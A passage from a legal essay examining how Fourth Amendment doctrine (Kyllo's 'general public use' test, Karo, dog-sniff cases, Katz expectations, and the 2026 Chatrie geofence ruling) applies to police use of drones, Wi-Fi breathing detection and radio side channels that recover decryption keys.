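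The state argued that anyone could buy such a camera, that small planes are everywhere in Alaska and that satellite pictures of the property were online. EFF, a digital-rights group, notes that governments have used such factors to justify warrantless surveillance elsewhere. In 1988, South Dakota's highest court approved aerial telephoto pictures of marijuana plants inside a home, partly because nobody had shown the lenses to be "special equipment not generally in use". A Wisconsin court followed in 1990, noting that the police had used "generally available standard and zoom lenses".

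The Alaska Supreme Court rejected the argument in *State of Alaska v. McKelvey* (2024). It wrote that commercial availability "is not an appropriate measure" of whether surveillance violates a reasonable expectation of privacy, because the protection would then shrink as technology advanced. The court also questioned the state's facts. Alaskans often fly in small planes, but the court saw no support for the idea that passengers regularly examine people's yards through powerful lenses. Passengers point their cameras at mountains and wildlife. So a court that considered only what the public does might also have ruled for McKelvey.

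*McKelvey* is more useful for its argument than for predicting what a federal court would do. The decision rests on the Alaska Constitution, which explicitly protects privacy, and Alaska's judges make a value judgment about how much surveillance a free society should accept. The court suggested that federal protection may be shrinking as devices spread, and the lower court had thought it "unlikely" that the flight violated the Fourth Amendment. Two of the five justices wanted to go further and require a warrant for targeted aerial surveillance of a home even without a lens.

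### Drones and other recent cases

The Oregon Court of Appeals has since reached opposite results about two kinds of camera. According to The Corvallis Advocate's *Police Surveillance Drones*, a state police sergeant noticed what looked like a huge growing operation on Sengdara Nakhiengchahn's land in June 2021, during an investigation that did not target her. Police examined her land from the air without a warrant. The court reversed her conviction under the state constitution (Oregon Court of Appeals, 2025), and Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon police erred in use of aerial surveillance camera for marijuana bust* (2025) described the ruling as the court's clearest message yet on such technology. In February 2026, however, the court held that using a pole camera was not a search under the same constitution or the Fourth Amendment (Oregon Court of Appeals, 2026). Cameras were equally common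 in both cases, so how common they were cannot explain the difference.

Other courts have decided drone cases without saying whether drones are in general public use. A Michigan township hired a drone operator to photograph a couple's property three times. The Institute for Justice (2024) reported that the state's supreme court let the township use the pictures in a zoning lawsuit even if the flights had violated the Fourth Amendment. Criminal Legal News' *Modern Drone Surveillance* describes another case, in which Judge Gilliam dismissed a lawsuit by a woman named Meyer, who said that officials had watched her with a drone. The judge did not think that *Kyllo* had clearly established a right against such flights, a question that does not depend on how common drones are.

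Some lawmakers and officials have limited drone surveillance without waiting for an answer to this question, using rules that don't depend on how many people own a drone. *Ohio Law Sets New Rules for Police Drone Searches, Surveillance* (2026) describes a state law that requires police to get a warrant before using a drone to observe the inside of a home or business, with exceptions such as emergencies. *ACLU Settles Lawsuit with Sonoma County* (2026), from the ACLU of Northern California, reports that the California county agreed to similar limits on its building inspectors' drone flights over homes.

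### What could a court count?

Lawful public ownership of the device is the easiest standard to meet. Four justices in *Riley*, the helicopter case, relied on something close to it. This standard would limit police very little, since almost every sensor discussed here is legal to buy.

Price is a little more informative. A thermal camera that plugs into a phone now sells for a few hundred dollars, a hobbyist's radar module that can detect a person sitting still can cost less than $20, and a basic Wi-Fi router costs less than $100. But a low price shows only that people could buy the device, and a high price does not always rule out public use, since the Supreme Court accepted the costly aerial camera in *Dow*.

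Sales figures record how many people bought a device, but not why. Plumbers and electricians use thermal cameras to find leaks and overheating wires, and householders use them to find missing insulation. A million such sales would show that thermal imaging is common, but not whether people use it to scan the house next door at three in the morning, which is the use Danny Kyllo complained about.

The share of people who use a device to watch others is the measure closest to what a homeowner can expect, but it is very hard to prove because nobody publishes statistics on how many people spy on their neighbours. The outcome would therefore depend largely on who has to supply the evidence. In the South Dakota case the lack of evidence favoured the police, and in *Tuggle* the judges required the defendant to show a reasonable expectation of privacy.

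*Kyllo* also left open whether police use counts towards general public use, which could matter a lot for drones. Techdirt's *surveillance drones*, a collection of news stories, reports that by February 2026 more than 1,000 police, fire and other emergency agencies had federal permission to run automated drone programmes.

*Naperville* defines a technology in general public use as one that is widely available and routinely used, but leaves open whether the public must routinely use it in the same way the police do. The judges took the word "routine" from *Ciraolo*, where the routine activity was flying, not looking for marijuana. The ordinary use of a plane still exposed what the police saw, because anyone who flies over a garden can see into it, but the ordinary use of a laptop doesn't reveal whether the woman next door is at home.

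### An officer outside with a laptop

Suppose an officer parks 15 metres from a house and uses a laptop to record the unencrypted feedback that devices inside send to the router. A model like LeakyBeam then detects someone breathing. The officer has used no special sensor and transmitted nothing. Whether the technique is in general public use depends on what the court counts as the technology.

| What the court counts | The situation in late 2026 | In general public use? |
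|---|---|---|
| Laptops and Wi-Fi routers | Most homes have them | Yes |
| Software that records Wi-Fi traffic | Free, and network engineers use it routinely | Probably |
| Wi-Fi motion sensing of any kind | Tens of millions of Comcast routers can do it, but the feature is off by default | Arguable |
| Models that detect a stranger's breathing from outside | Research teams have built them | No |
| Watching a neighbour's home through its Wi-Fi | Almost nobody does it | No |

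If someone released the model as a free app and a million people downloaded it, there would be roughly 90 times as many copies as there were thermal imagers in the *Kyllo* record. If one user in a thousand pointed the app at a neighbour, 1,000 people would be doing what the officer did, or fewer than one per 100,000 American households. A court could reasonably call the technique common based on the number of copies, but would have to call it rare if it counted only the people who use the app to watch others. The officer's conduct and the privacy of the person indoors are the same under either count.

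Under the case law, counting only the hardware seems wrong. In *Kyllo*, the justices argued about the number of thermal imagers, not the number of cameras, and in *Denson* the court did not suggest that the police radar was harmless because many cars and boats carry radar. In both cases the relevant technology was the one that could reveal what was happening indoors, which a laptop cannot do until someone adds the model.

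*Naperville* is less consistent. The judges cited commercial products that work out which appliances a household is using when they considered how much the readings revealed, but counted only meters when they considered public use. If software makes a search more intrusive, the court should presumably also count it when deciding whether the technology is in general public use.

Even if a court counts the model as part of the sensing technique, police might have a much better version than the public's free app. *Tuggle* suggests that this gap might not help the homeowner. The judges there thought that remote control and stored footage made no difference, although an ordinary phone camera does not offer an 18-month view of someone else's house. A court could likewise treat a police model that detects nearly everyone as an improved copy of an app that often fails. To avoid that, it would have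 to ask what people can reliably learn from the public version.

### The case for the test

The idea behind general public use is sensible, because people arrange their privacy around what others can do. Someone who undresses at a lit window knows that passers-by can see in, and probably that they carry phones with cameras, so it would be strange to require only police officers to look away. Officers also need to know what they may do without asking a judge, and a rule that lets them use the same everyday tools as everyone else looks easy to follow.

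The first part of this defence works best where people know about a risk and can do something about it. The Alaska court reasoned that police may look at a yard from the road because the owner could have put up a fence or planted trees, but that nobody can reasonably roof over a garden to keep out planes. Wi-Fi sensing is even harder to block. Closing the curtains does nothing, and a household would have to switch off its router, television and speakers to stop the signals. Most people also don't know that the risk exists. They bought the router to watch films, so its popularity is poor evidence that they expect neighbours to track them with it. The Supreme Court's doubts in *Chatrie* about counting users support this view.

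The test gives police clear guidance at the extremes. An officer can safely assume that a torch and a phone camera are in general public use and that a through-wall radar is not. For techniques in between, an officer would have to predict which technology a court will consider, whose use of it will count and how much use is enough. Seventeen years after *Kyllo*, three appellate judges who had time to study the question still called the limits unclear, and an officer who has to decide quickly is unlikely to find them clearer.

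Dropping the qualification would also cause trouble, because without some exception for ordinary tools, police might need a warrant to shine a torch through an uncurtained window. One option is to exempt common devices only when police use them as the public ordinarily does, which is roughly how the Alaska justices dealt with the state's claims about planes and cameras. This would exempt the torch but not the officer's laptop, however many people had downloaded the app. But even this version could fail to protect people in blocks of flats. Comcast's motion feature can already detect a neighbour's movements through a shared wall when a customer uses it as intended, and if enough customers turn it on, detecting the people next door will be part of its ordinary use.

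## Is it a search to analyse a signal that anyone could receive?

An officer could record a household's Wi-Fi traffic from the street with a laptop, then use a model to look for signs of breathing in it. Whether this technique is in general public use matters only if the recording, the analysis, or the two together could be a search. A prosecutor can argue that neither step could be a search.

The argument that this is not a search starts from the fact that the signal has already left the house when it reaches the laptop. The officer is standing where anyone may stand, and anyone there with a laptop could receive the same signal. The officer then only has to work out what it means, which on this view is not searching. Detectives often draw conclusions about the inside of a house from closed curtains or a car in the drive, and nobody thinks they need a warrant for that.

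Together, these steps would permit almost any surveillance, even though each sounds reasonable. They would permit the FBI to record Charles Katz, because his voice had already left the telephone booth when the microphone picked it up. They would also permit someone to recover speech by aiming a radar at a crisp packet, because the radar receives only reflected radio waves, which nobody can hear as words until software has processed them. At least one step must therefore fail in some cases, but it is hard to say which.

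### Stevens, Scalia and the pizza

In *Kyllo*, the U.S. Supreme Court's thermal-imaging case, the justices argued about whether drawing a conclusion can be a search. Justice Stevens distinguished surveillance through a wall from the "thought processes" people use to draw inferences from public information. The agents had measured a warm roof and concluded that there were lamps under it, and Stevens thought it absurd to call that reasoning a search, whether the conclusion was right or wrong. He imagined an officer with an infrared camera who sees a man slip into a house at night carrying a pizza and concludes that someone who likes pizza is now inside. On a broad reading of the majority's rule, drawing that conclusion would be a search of the home.

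Justice Scalia (2001), in *Danny Lee Kyllo, Petitioner v. United States*, replied that exempting inferences would also exempt the through-the-wall radar that Stevens wanted to restrict, because radar does not produce an "8-by-10 Kodak glossy that needs no analysis". Stevens then explained in a footnote that he meant only that an inference alone cannot be a search. Scalia wrote that "we certainly agree" with that, but that it had no bearing on whether measuring the heat was a search.

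The justices therefore disagreed less than it first appears. All nine accepted that an inference alone is not a search, and the majority held that the measurement was the search. That approach works well when measurement and inference are easy to tell apart, as they more or less were with the imager, which produced a picture for an agent to interpret. With Wi-Fi sensing, software does nearly all of both. The laptop records a long list of angles, and no officer could tell from reading it that someone was breathing.

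Most digital sensors also do some analysis of their own. The imager turned infrared radiation into shades of grey, and a police radar subtracts the reflections from walls and furniture before it indicates that someone is there. If analysis on a separate computer counted as mere thought, police could avoid *Kyllo* by moving the software from the sensor to a laptop.

The wording of Scalia's rule suggests a way round this. It covers "obtaining" information about the interior of a home with sense-enhancing technology, and the officer has obtained no such information until the model has run. On this reading, the capture and the automated analysis form a single act, and only the officer's own inference from the result falls outside the search, for instance that a man who is at home every weekday afternoon may have lost his job. But a judge could read the opinion more literally, because the footnote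 refers to the *measurement* of emanations, and the laptop measured only ordinary data packets.

### A can of ether in Taos

Scalia's main authority on inference was *United States v. Karo* (1984). In 1980, federal drug agents learned that James Karo and two other men had ordered 50 gallons of ether, which an informant said they would use to extract cocaine from clothing. The agents put a beeper, a small radio transmitter, in one of the cans. Over the next few months they followed the can through several houses and two storage facilities to a rented house in Taos, New Mexico.

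The U.S. Supreme Court held that handing Karo the can was not a search, because nobody was monitoring the beeper inside and it therefore "conveyed no information at all". Otherwise, the Court reasoned, a policeman carrying a powerful directional microphone down a street would be searching the homes he passed even with the microphone switched off. It wrote that the Fourth Amendment is concerned with "the exploitation of technological advances", not "their mere existence".

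Monitoring the beeper while the can was inside the Taos house was a search, even though the signal had left the house and the agents had received it from outside and inferred the can's position from its direction. The Court conceded that monitoring a beeper is less intrusive than a full search, but it had still revealed a "critical fact about the interior" that the agents could not have observed from outside.

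The government wanted to be free to find out electronically whether an article, "or a person, for that matter", was in a home at a particular time. The Court refused to allow this, and LeakyBeam does something very close to it when it detects an occupant from Wi-Fi feedback. A prosecutor's best reply is probably that the agents had supplied the beeper, whereas a household buys its own router. That difference is real, but the Court found a search in *Kyllo* even though the agents there had not planted anything.

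The agents had also smelled ether from the pavement near one house and outside a particular locker, and the Court did not object to their locating the locker by smell. It also let the prosecution use the evidence from Taos, because the warrant application was strong enough without the beeper readings.

### Rubbish and borrowed Wi-Fi

Stevens compared the agents' conclusions about Kyllo's home with what police might infer from discarded rubbish. In *California v. Greenwood* (1988), the Court had held that people have no protected privacy interest in rubbish they leave on the street for collection. A bag of it can reveal what a household eats and reads and which medicines it takes, so the case is good support for the idea that information about a home can lose its protection once it leaves the home. But a Wi-Fi signal affected by someone's breathing differs from rubbish in two ways. People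 put their rubbish out on purpose and can shred a letter first, whereas nobody chooses to have their breathing affect the signal. Anyone who opens the bag can also read what is in it, while a neighbour whose laptop receives the same Wi-Fi packets learns nothing from them.

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a case closer to Wi-Fi sensing in *United States v. Stanley* (2014). An officer was looking for someone who had used a neighbour's Wi-Fi to share child sexual abuse images. He used a program called MoocherHunter to measure the strength of the signal from the suspect's wireless card. The reading rose as he pointed a directional antenna towards the card and moved closer, which led police to Stanley's apartment.

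The court acknowledged that *Kyllo*'s wording, taken in the abstract, could cover the use of this program. The program detected radio waves that people cannot sense and revealed that the card was inside a home, and the government did not claim that the program was in general public use. But the court found no search, because Stanley had deliberately sent his signal across the street to someone else's router.

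That reasoning does not extend easily to incidental signals. A family watching a film sends packets on purpose, but to its own router, and a child asleep in the next room is not sending anything. A closer comparison with Stanley would be someone who logs in to a stranger's network without expecting to be detected.

### The dog that reports only one thing

Cases on drug-sniffing police dogs are the best precedent for the view that analysis can be harmless. In *United States v. Place* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a drug dog's sniff of luggage at an airport was not a search, and in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) it held the same for a sniff of a car at a traffic stop. The dog takes in every smell that escapes from a suitcase, including some that would embarrass the owner, but it responds only to drugs. The Court reasoned that nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in possessing contraband,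 so a method that reveals nothing else does not invade legitimate privacy. This reasoning depends almost entirely on what the dog reports.

*Data Mining, Dog Sniffs, and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), an unsigned note in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies this to software. The note argues that an algorithm could examine large government databases without conducting a search if police obtained the data lawfully, the algorithm could recognise only illegal activity, no human could see private information before there was probable cause, and false alarms were rare. It also cites Kerr's view that a computer's analysis of private information is not a search until a person sees the result.

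Few of the sensing methods discussed so far could satisfy the condition about illegal activity. Being at home is lawful, and a keystroke decoder outputs everything a person types. Even a program that searched meter readings only for cannabis growers' lamps would flag people who grow tomatoes under the same lamps. A model might in principle process every conversation in a house and report only the drug deals, but the note accepts that feeding a program intimate bedroom conversations would be unconstitutional, so some limit on capture has to remain.

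In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), officers brought a drug-sniffing dog onto the front porch of a house. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that this was a search because they had physically intruded on the *curtilage*, the area immediately around a home. The majority did not decide whether a sniff without any intrusion would violate a reasonable expectation of privacy. Three of its five justices thought it would, because they believed *Kyllo* had already settled the point, while the four dissenters thought it would not.

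*Jardines* left open a question that arises in the corridor of an apartment building. At about 3 a.m. on 7 August 2019, agents in Maryland took a drug dog to the door of Eric Johnson's apartment without a warrant, and the dog alerted near the bottom of the door. They used the alert to get a warrant and found drugs and a handgun. Johnson was sentenced to twelve and a half years in prison.

In 2025 the Fourth Circuit upheld Johnson's conviction in an opinion by Judge Pamela Harris. She reasoned that the agents had not intruded on his property because the corridor was shared. She read *Place* and *Caballes* as applying wherever the dog sniffs, including at the door of a home. She distinguished the thermal imager in *Kyllo* because it can reveal innocent activity.

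A *Harvard Law Review* comment, also called *United States v. Johnson* (2026), finds the distinction between dogs and imagers convincing but argues that the court extended the rule from airports to homes without enough analysis. *Place* referred expressly to luggage in a public place, and weighed the government's interest in catching drug couriers, who do not stay at an airport for long. *Caballes* referred to a lawful traffic stop. If those cases had settled the question everywhere, the justices in *Jardines* would have had no reason to leave it open. The comment warns that police may now walk dogs along corridors to sniff at each door.

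The comment seems right about the precedents, but it is less convincing on why the place should matter if the dog reveals only contraband. It argues that *Katz* depends on what society accepts, and that many people who tolerate a dog at an airport would object to one at their door at three in the morning. The Second and Seventh Circuits have found that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy against such sniffs at home. Johnson's petition to the Supreme Court, *Johnson v. United States* (2025), lists the Eighth Circuit and the highest courts of Maryland, Minnesota and North Dakota as agreeing with the Fourth Circuit.

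The rule is more settled for cars, although touching one can still matter. In *United States of America v. George Ostertag*, Judge Murphy (2026) wrote for the Tenth Circuit that a dog had not conducted a search by sniffing a car from the roadside. Her second sniff, with her paws on the bodywork, may have been a search, but the officers already had probable cause by then.

*Johnson* does little to support police use of Wi-Fi or radar. Judge Harris exempted the dog because it cannot reveal lawful activity, but almost everything a breathing detector reveals is lawful.

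### Keys recovered from radio noise

An incidental signal can reveal a decryption key as well as a conversation or a fact about a room. Researchers at LEISec, a laboratory for experimental information security, extracted secret decryption keys from laptops by measuring their radio emissions for a few seconds from half a metre away. They used a consumer radio receiver or a cheap USB receiver. A key is a long number that lets whoever has it read everything encrypted for it.

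In *Everything Radiates* (2017), the legal researcher Riana Pfefferkorn asked whether the Fourth Amendment regulates this kind of attack. As encryption became the default in consumer products, police complained that they were losing access to evidence. Pfefferkorn thought they might eventually turn to side channels, although this was not a known police tactic at the time. A court would then have to examine what information the police acquired, from where, and how. She found that the Supreme Court's decisions gave no clear or predictable guidance on those points.

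Police can record a laptop's radio noise, analyse it to recover a decryption key, and use the key to read years of private messages. What a court treats them as having acquired depends on how many of these steps it considers. It would be artificial to consider only the recording, in which a judge would see nothing worth protecting, because police capture the noise only to get the key and want the key only to read the messages.

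The laptop's location can change the legal result even if the key is the same. If police record the laptop through a party wall while it is on a kitchen table, they have used technology to learn something from inside a home. If it is on a café table, *Kyllo* does not apply, and the owner has to rely on *Katz*. Touching the laptop to get the key would probably be a physical intrusion, but using a receiver half a metre away involves no contact. The equipment is cheap and ordinary, so a court that considered only the receiver might conclude that the technique was in general public use.

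Pfefferkorn calls *Kyllo* the touchstone for analysing such attacks. The resemblance is close, since the agents in that case also stood outside and passively measured something that a person's equipment gave off unintentionally. Yet she concludes that the Court's present framework cannot adequately protect privacy from erosion by new technology. One difficulty is that *Kyllo* protects a place, while the key belongs to a computer that moves with its owner.

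### Recordings that become readable later

If software can extract a key from noise, the sensitivity of a recording depends on the software available to analyse it. *When Enough Is Enough* (Bellovin, Hutchins and colleagues, 2014) made a similar point about location data. In a contest organised by Nokia, researchers had estimated people's age, gender, occupation and marital status from their location histories alone. More data generally improved such predictions, but not always gradually. In a 2012 study, the ability to infer people's ethnicity from their phone data stayed flat for five weeks, then jumped, and jumped again after 28 weeks.

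Bellovin and colleagues suggest using experiments like these to decide when police need a warrant. Once officers collect enough data to support predictions above a chosen level of accuracy, the collection would generally count as an unreasonable search unless they had a warrant. The search would happen when police collect the data, but whether the collection counts as a search would depend on what analysis could reveal.

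In the keystroke experiments, Okada and colleagues' system did badly with 100 keystrokes and well with 150, so a court could draw a line somewhere between the two. But an older decoder still did badly with 150, so the right place for the line depends on the model and changes whenever someone builds a better one.

Suppose that in 2016 police recorded the Wi-Fi traffic around a house while investigating the misuse of a neighbour's network, and kept the file. Ten years later, a detective analyses it with a model that detects breathing and learns whether a murder suspect was at home on the night in question. Nobody at the police station could have learned that from the file in 2016, so a court might say that recording it was not a search. If the analysis is only an inference, it was not a search either. Police would then have used technology to find out what was happening inside a home without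 ever conducting a search, which is very hard to reconcile with *Kyllo*.

One solution is to set stricter rules for collecting signals. Bellovin and colleagues argue that such rules should account for foreseeable improvements in machine learning, including future algorithms that police run on older data. Scalia likewise wanted his rule to take account of systems still in development. But the officer in 2016 would have had to anticipate research published in 2025. If officers had to assume that any signal might become readable one day, they would need a warrant to record almost anything near a house.

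Treating the later analysis as the search fits *Karo* better, because the beeper in that case did no harm until agents monitored it. The detective would need a warrant before running the model, when the purpose is clear and a judge can assess it. This rule would apply only where software extracts facts about a home that a person examining the recording could not perceive, so officers could still reread old notes or look again at old photographs.

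This approach also has a serious weakness, because an agency could record the Wi-Fi traffic of a whole city for years and argue that the archive was no more a search than the switched-off microphone in *Karo*. That comparison is weak, since a microphone that is off collects nothing, while any official or thief with the right model can read an archive. Waiting might even help the police if a court judged general public use on the day of the analysis, because a technique that was rare when they made the recording might have become common by then.

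### When the model is wrong

A search is still a search when it leads to a mistaken conclusion. An officer who opens a kitchen cupboard without a warrant and mistakes oregano for cannabis has searched the kitchen. If using a sensor counted as a search only when its results were accurate, police would be freest to use the least reliable sensors. An accuracy threshold carries some of this risk, because officers would be free to collect data for guesses that fall below it, and a bad guess can still lead them to the wrong address.

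Error matters more when police use the result to ask for a warrant to enter, because they then have to show probable cause. Take again a detector that is right 95 per cent of the time, used where 1 home in 100 has the activity it looks for. The probability that an alarm is correct is

P(activity | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

The Supreme Court has never set a percentage for probable cause, but an alarm that is wrong five times in six looks weak by itself. If police used the detector only on homes they had received a tip about, and one in five of those homes had the activity, the same alarm would be right about 83 per cent of the time.

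If the errors in two readings of the same home were independent, a second alarm would raise the probability from 16 to 78 per cent. In practice the increase is smaller, because the cause of the first error is often still there. Lamps over tomato seedlings that caused one false alarm, for example, will probably cause another.

Courts have faced the same problem with dogs. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court confirmed that an alert can establish probable cause and treated the dog's reliability as relevant. Justice David Souter, dissenting in *Caballes*, had cited reported false-positive rates of between 7 and 60 per cent. In a 2014 experiment cited in *United States v. Johnson*, between 13 and 18 per cent of trained police dogs' alerts to amphetamine, cocaine and heroin were false. But that share depends on how often drugs are present, which is presumably much more often in experiments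 than in apartments. An equally skilled dog would give a higher proportion of false alerts in a corridor where only one apartment in 100 contained drugs.

Recovered speech is harder to assess because a generative model can produce words that no one said, and a judge cannot determine from an average error rate whether the suspect said the sentence at issue.

Whether sensing is a search also affects how often its alarms are right. If it is not a search, police can point a detector at every home in a street. Most of those homes will contain nothing for it to find, so most of the alarms may be false. A warrant requirement would limit police to homes they already have good reason to suspect, where an alarm is much more likely to be correct.

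## Can an expectation of privacy stay reasonable once inference is common?

*Kyllo* does not clearly settle cases where the person is in a café or the device has become common, so a court has to fall back on *Katz* and ask whether the person's expectation of privacy was reasonable. Richard Posner called this test circular in 1979, as Kugler and Strahilevitz recount in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity*, because what people reasonably expect depends partly on what courts already protect.

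Consumer sensing products, as well as court rulings, could make the expectation-of-privacy test circular. If most households turned on a feature like Comcast's WiFi Motion and got used to seeing on their phones that someone next door had crossed the room, many would stop expecting their own movements to go unnoticed. If the law followed their expectations, police could monitor those movements without a warrant, even though no court or legislature had decided to remove that protection.

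### What people expect and what they are entitled to

The "reasonable expectation" in *Katz* can be read empirically, as what most people think others will do, or normatively, as what people are entitled to. A survey could in principle answer the empirical question but not the normative one. Someone who leaves a bicycle unlocked outside a station may fully expect a thief to take it and still be entitled to find it there. If sensing becomes common, people automatically lose protection only under the empirical reading.

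The Supreme Court used both readings in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), in which police had a telephone company record the numbers a robbery suspect dialled from home. Justice Harry Blackmun doubted that people in general actually expected the numbers they dialled to stay private. The National Constitution Center's *Administering the Fourth Amendment in the Digital Age* points out that he considered the influences that would lower such an expectation and none that would support it.

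In a footnote, however, Blackmun imagined the government announcing on national television that officers could now enter any home without a warrant. People might then stop expecting privacy at home. He wrote that expectations "conditioned" in this way could play no meaningful role in deciding what the Fourth Amendment protects, and that "a normative inquiry would be proper".

Under the footnote, a government cannot abolish a right by announcing that it is gone. It is less clear whether the footnote covers a motion-sensing router feature that millions of people choose because they want to know when their children get home. Blackmun was concerned with influences "alien to well-recognized Fourth Amendment freedoms", and an ordinary purchase may not be one. But people who buy a motion sensor for their hallway have not agreed to let police monitor it, so a court could reasonably decide that the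 purchase does not reduce the privacy they are entitled to expect from the state.

### Do expectations follow the law?

Kugler and Strahilevitz used a 2014 Supreme Court case, *Riley v. California*, to test whether rulings change what people expect. The Court ruled unanimously that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have just arrested, and the press covered the decision heavily. The researchers surveyed 700 Americans two weeks before the decision, 751 a week after it, 1,399 a year later and 1,294 a year after that.

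The survey described eight searches of an arrested person's phone, such as reading recent text messages. Before the ruling, people thought on average that police needed a warrant for 66 per cent of them. The figure was 72 per cent a week after the ruling, but it was back to 66 a year later and 65 a year after that. Only the 40 per cent who said they had heard of the ruling showed any change. Views about physical searches, such as opening a backpack, stayed about the same.

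Court rulings therefore seem to have little lasting effect on expectations of privacy. But *Riley* increased privacy, and Kugler and Strahilevitz acknowledge that people may react differently when a court reduces it. They also cannot rule out a slow drift in expectations over decades.

Some of their other results are less reassuring. They asked respondents to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), whether police would violate people's reasonable expectations by remotely switching on a suspect's webcam. The average fell from 4.03 to 3.75 in two years. For facial recognition at a stadium, it fell from 2.67 to 2.47. *Riley* is an unlikely cause, because the averages barely moved in the week after the decision and later fell, even though the ruling strengthened privacy protection. The declines are small and their cause is unknown, but they are what one would expect if familiarity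 with a technology weakens expectations of privacy.

Kugler and Strahilevitz argue that the public rarely sees police methods and so has little chance to get used to them. This is probably true of police radar, but less true of Wi-Fi motion sensing, which customers can watch working in an app. They also argue that it is to the public's credit if its expectations adapt slowly to a changing world. That is a fair reply to the charge that the test is incoherent, but it does not help someone whose privacy at home depends on the old expectation.

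Comparisons over longer periods also suggest that privacy expectations are stable. In a 1993 study by Christopher Slobogin and Joseph Schumacher, 217 people rated how intrusive 50 police methods were. In *Katz's Imperfect Circle* (2024), Jacobi and Jaeger had 118 American adults from a website for paid tasks rate 15 of the same methods. The average ratings from the two studies had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Looking through someone's bank records scored 72 out of 100 in 1993 and 86 in the new survey, almost as high as searching a bedroom. People still regarded looking through bank records as highly intrusive decades after the third-party doctrine removed Fourth Amendment protection from those records.

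People found only one method significantly less intrusive than before: questioning someone on a public pavement for ten minutes, which fell from 70 to 46. Jacobi and Jaeger suggest that publicity about stop-and-frisk policing, or experience of it, may have accustomed people to such stops. One result out of 15, from two differently recruited samples, is weak evidence. Still, street stops are among the most visible things police do, so they are the first place to look for people getting used to a practice.

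The people in this survey did not see new technology as normal. They gave a score of 81 to a camera drone flying 400 yards above a back yard and 67 to watching someone in a yard through binoculars. A single survey cannot show whether the drone's score will fall once drones are common.

Jacobi and Jaeger also ran an experiment with the same 118 people. They described police getting information stored by a new technology, and said that 23, 51, 74 or 89 per cent of society believed people could reasonably expect privacy in it. Participants expected less privacy when they read that only 23 per cent of society believed this. Whether the majority was 51 or 89 per cent made no difference. In the published article, Jacobi and Jaeger (2025) conclude that people's beliefs depend heavily on what they hear others think, and little on precedent or government action.

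A narrower kind of circularity remains. If newspapers reported that most people no longer expected privacy from Wi-Fi sensing, the report itself might lead fewer people to say they expected it in the next survey. Neither research team tested whether people mind a practice less after learning that it has become common, which is the question that matters most for sensing.

Jacobi and Jaeger want courts to use surveys anyway, because judges otherwise tend to mistake their own expectations for society's. This would not be very new, since the Supreme Court was used to treating social science as fact by the 1930s, according to Fradella's *Empirical Scholarship in Privacy Jurisprudence* (2024). But the wording of a survey can change its result. Kugler and Strahilevitz found that people expected considerably less privacy when a question called the person a criminal "suspect". The 1993 ratings also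 used the word "intrusive", which does not mean "unexpected", since people can hate something they expect.

### Expectations from before the technology

In its location-tracking cases, the Supreme Court has mostly avoided the problem by looking to past expectations of privacy. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police used a beeper to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Court found no search, because anyone could have seen the car on public roads, but said that "different constitutional principles" might apply to more sweeping surveillance.

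In *Jones* (2012), police used a tracking device to record a car's movements for 28 days. The Court decided the case on the physical intrusion, but five justices also thought that such long monitoring invaded privacy. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that people had never expected police to record a car's every movement, because for the most part police "simply could not" do it.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) applied this reasoning to records of which phone masts a suspect's phone had connected to, and held that obtaining seven days of those records was a search. The Court limited its holding to periods of at least a week. The Congressional Research Service notes that some federal courts have since been reluctant to extend *Carpenter* to other digital records.

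Under this approach, the expectation comes from the practical limits on policing before the technology existed, so it does not matter how common the technology later becomes. That would help the typist in the café, because until recently a stranger who heard the keys could not have worked out the words. The weakness is that a judge has to choose which date's limits count. A teenager today has always lived with phones that record their owners' movements, so it is a little odd to say that the teenager's expectations come from the 1980s. The approach makes more sense as a normative rule that people keep the privacy the old limits gave them, whether or not they remember those limits.

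### A robbery in Midlothian

*Chatrie v. United States* tested how far *Carpenter* extended. At about 4.50 p.m. on 20 May 2019, an armed man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witness accounts and security footage indicated that he had approached from a church next door, apparently talking on a phone, but the police could not identify him.

In June, investigators obtained a *geofence warrant*, which orders a company to hand over data about phones in a certain area at a certain time. The warrant went to Google, whose optional Location History service had been turned on by more than 500 million people. The service recorded each user's position every two minutes or so, could place a phone to within 20 metres, and could sometimes tell which floor of a building it was on.

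Google first gave police anonymous records for 19 people who had been within 150 metres of the credit union in the hour around the robbery. The officers chose nine, and Google supplied two hours of those people's movements, including movements outside the 150-metre radius. The officers then chose three, and Google named them. One was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential neighbourhood right after it.

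The trial judge ruled that the warrant was unconstitutional but admitted the evidence because officers had relied on it in good faith. A panel of appeals judges held that there had been no search. The full appeals court then reconsidered the case and split seven to seven on that question.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that police had conducted a search when they acquired the location data. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the majority opinion, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Jackson. Justice Gorsuch agreed only with the result. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Chatrie will probably not benefit from the ruling because the good-faith exception will almost certainly apply, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026).

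### Two hours is long enough

The government argued that two hours of movements reveal too little to count. Kagan replied that a single trip to a psychiatrist, a defence lawyer or a political rally can be private, and that the Fourth Amendment does not give police a grace period. She noted that the recordings in *Katz* totalled only 18 minutes. She also asked how a time limit would work. If six hours of data were exempt from the Amendment, could an officer request the morning's data and then, half an hour later, the afternoon's?

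The government accepted that tracking someone into a private home would "probably" be a search, but said Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan replied, quoting a 1948 case, that a search is "good or bad when it starts". An officer cannot know beforehand what the data will show, so the search's legal status cannot depend on what turns up.

This rule would help people whose homes police scan. If pointing a breathing detector at a house is a search, police cannot excuse it afterwards by showing that the house was empty. The rule is harder to apply to Wi-Fi traffic that police record now and analyse years later, because it is unclear when that search starts.

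### Why the Court would not count users

The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to share his movements. Only about a third of Google's account holders used Location History, so people could evidently manage without it. At the hearing, the government's lawyer said the case would be "much closer" if 80 per cent of active users had turned it on.

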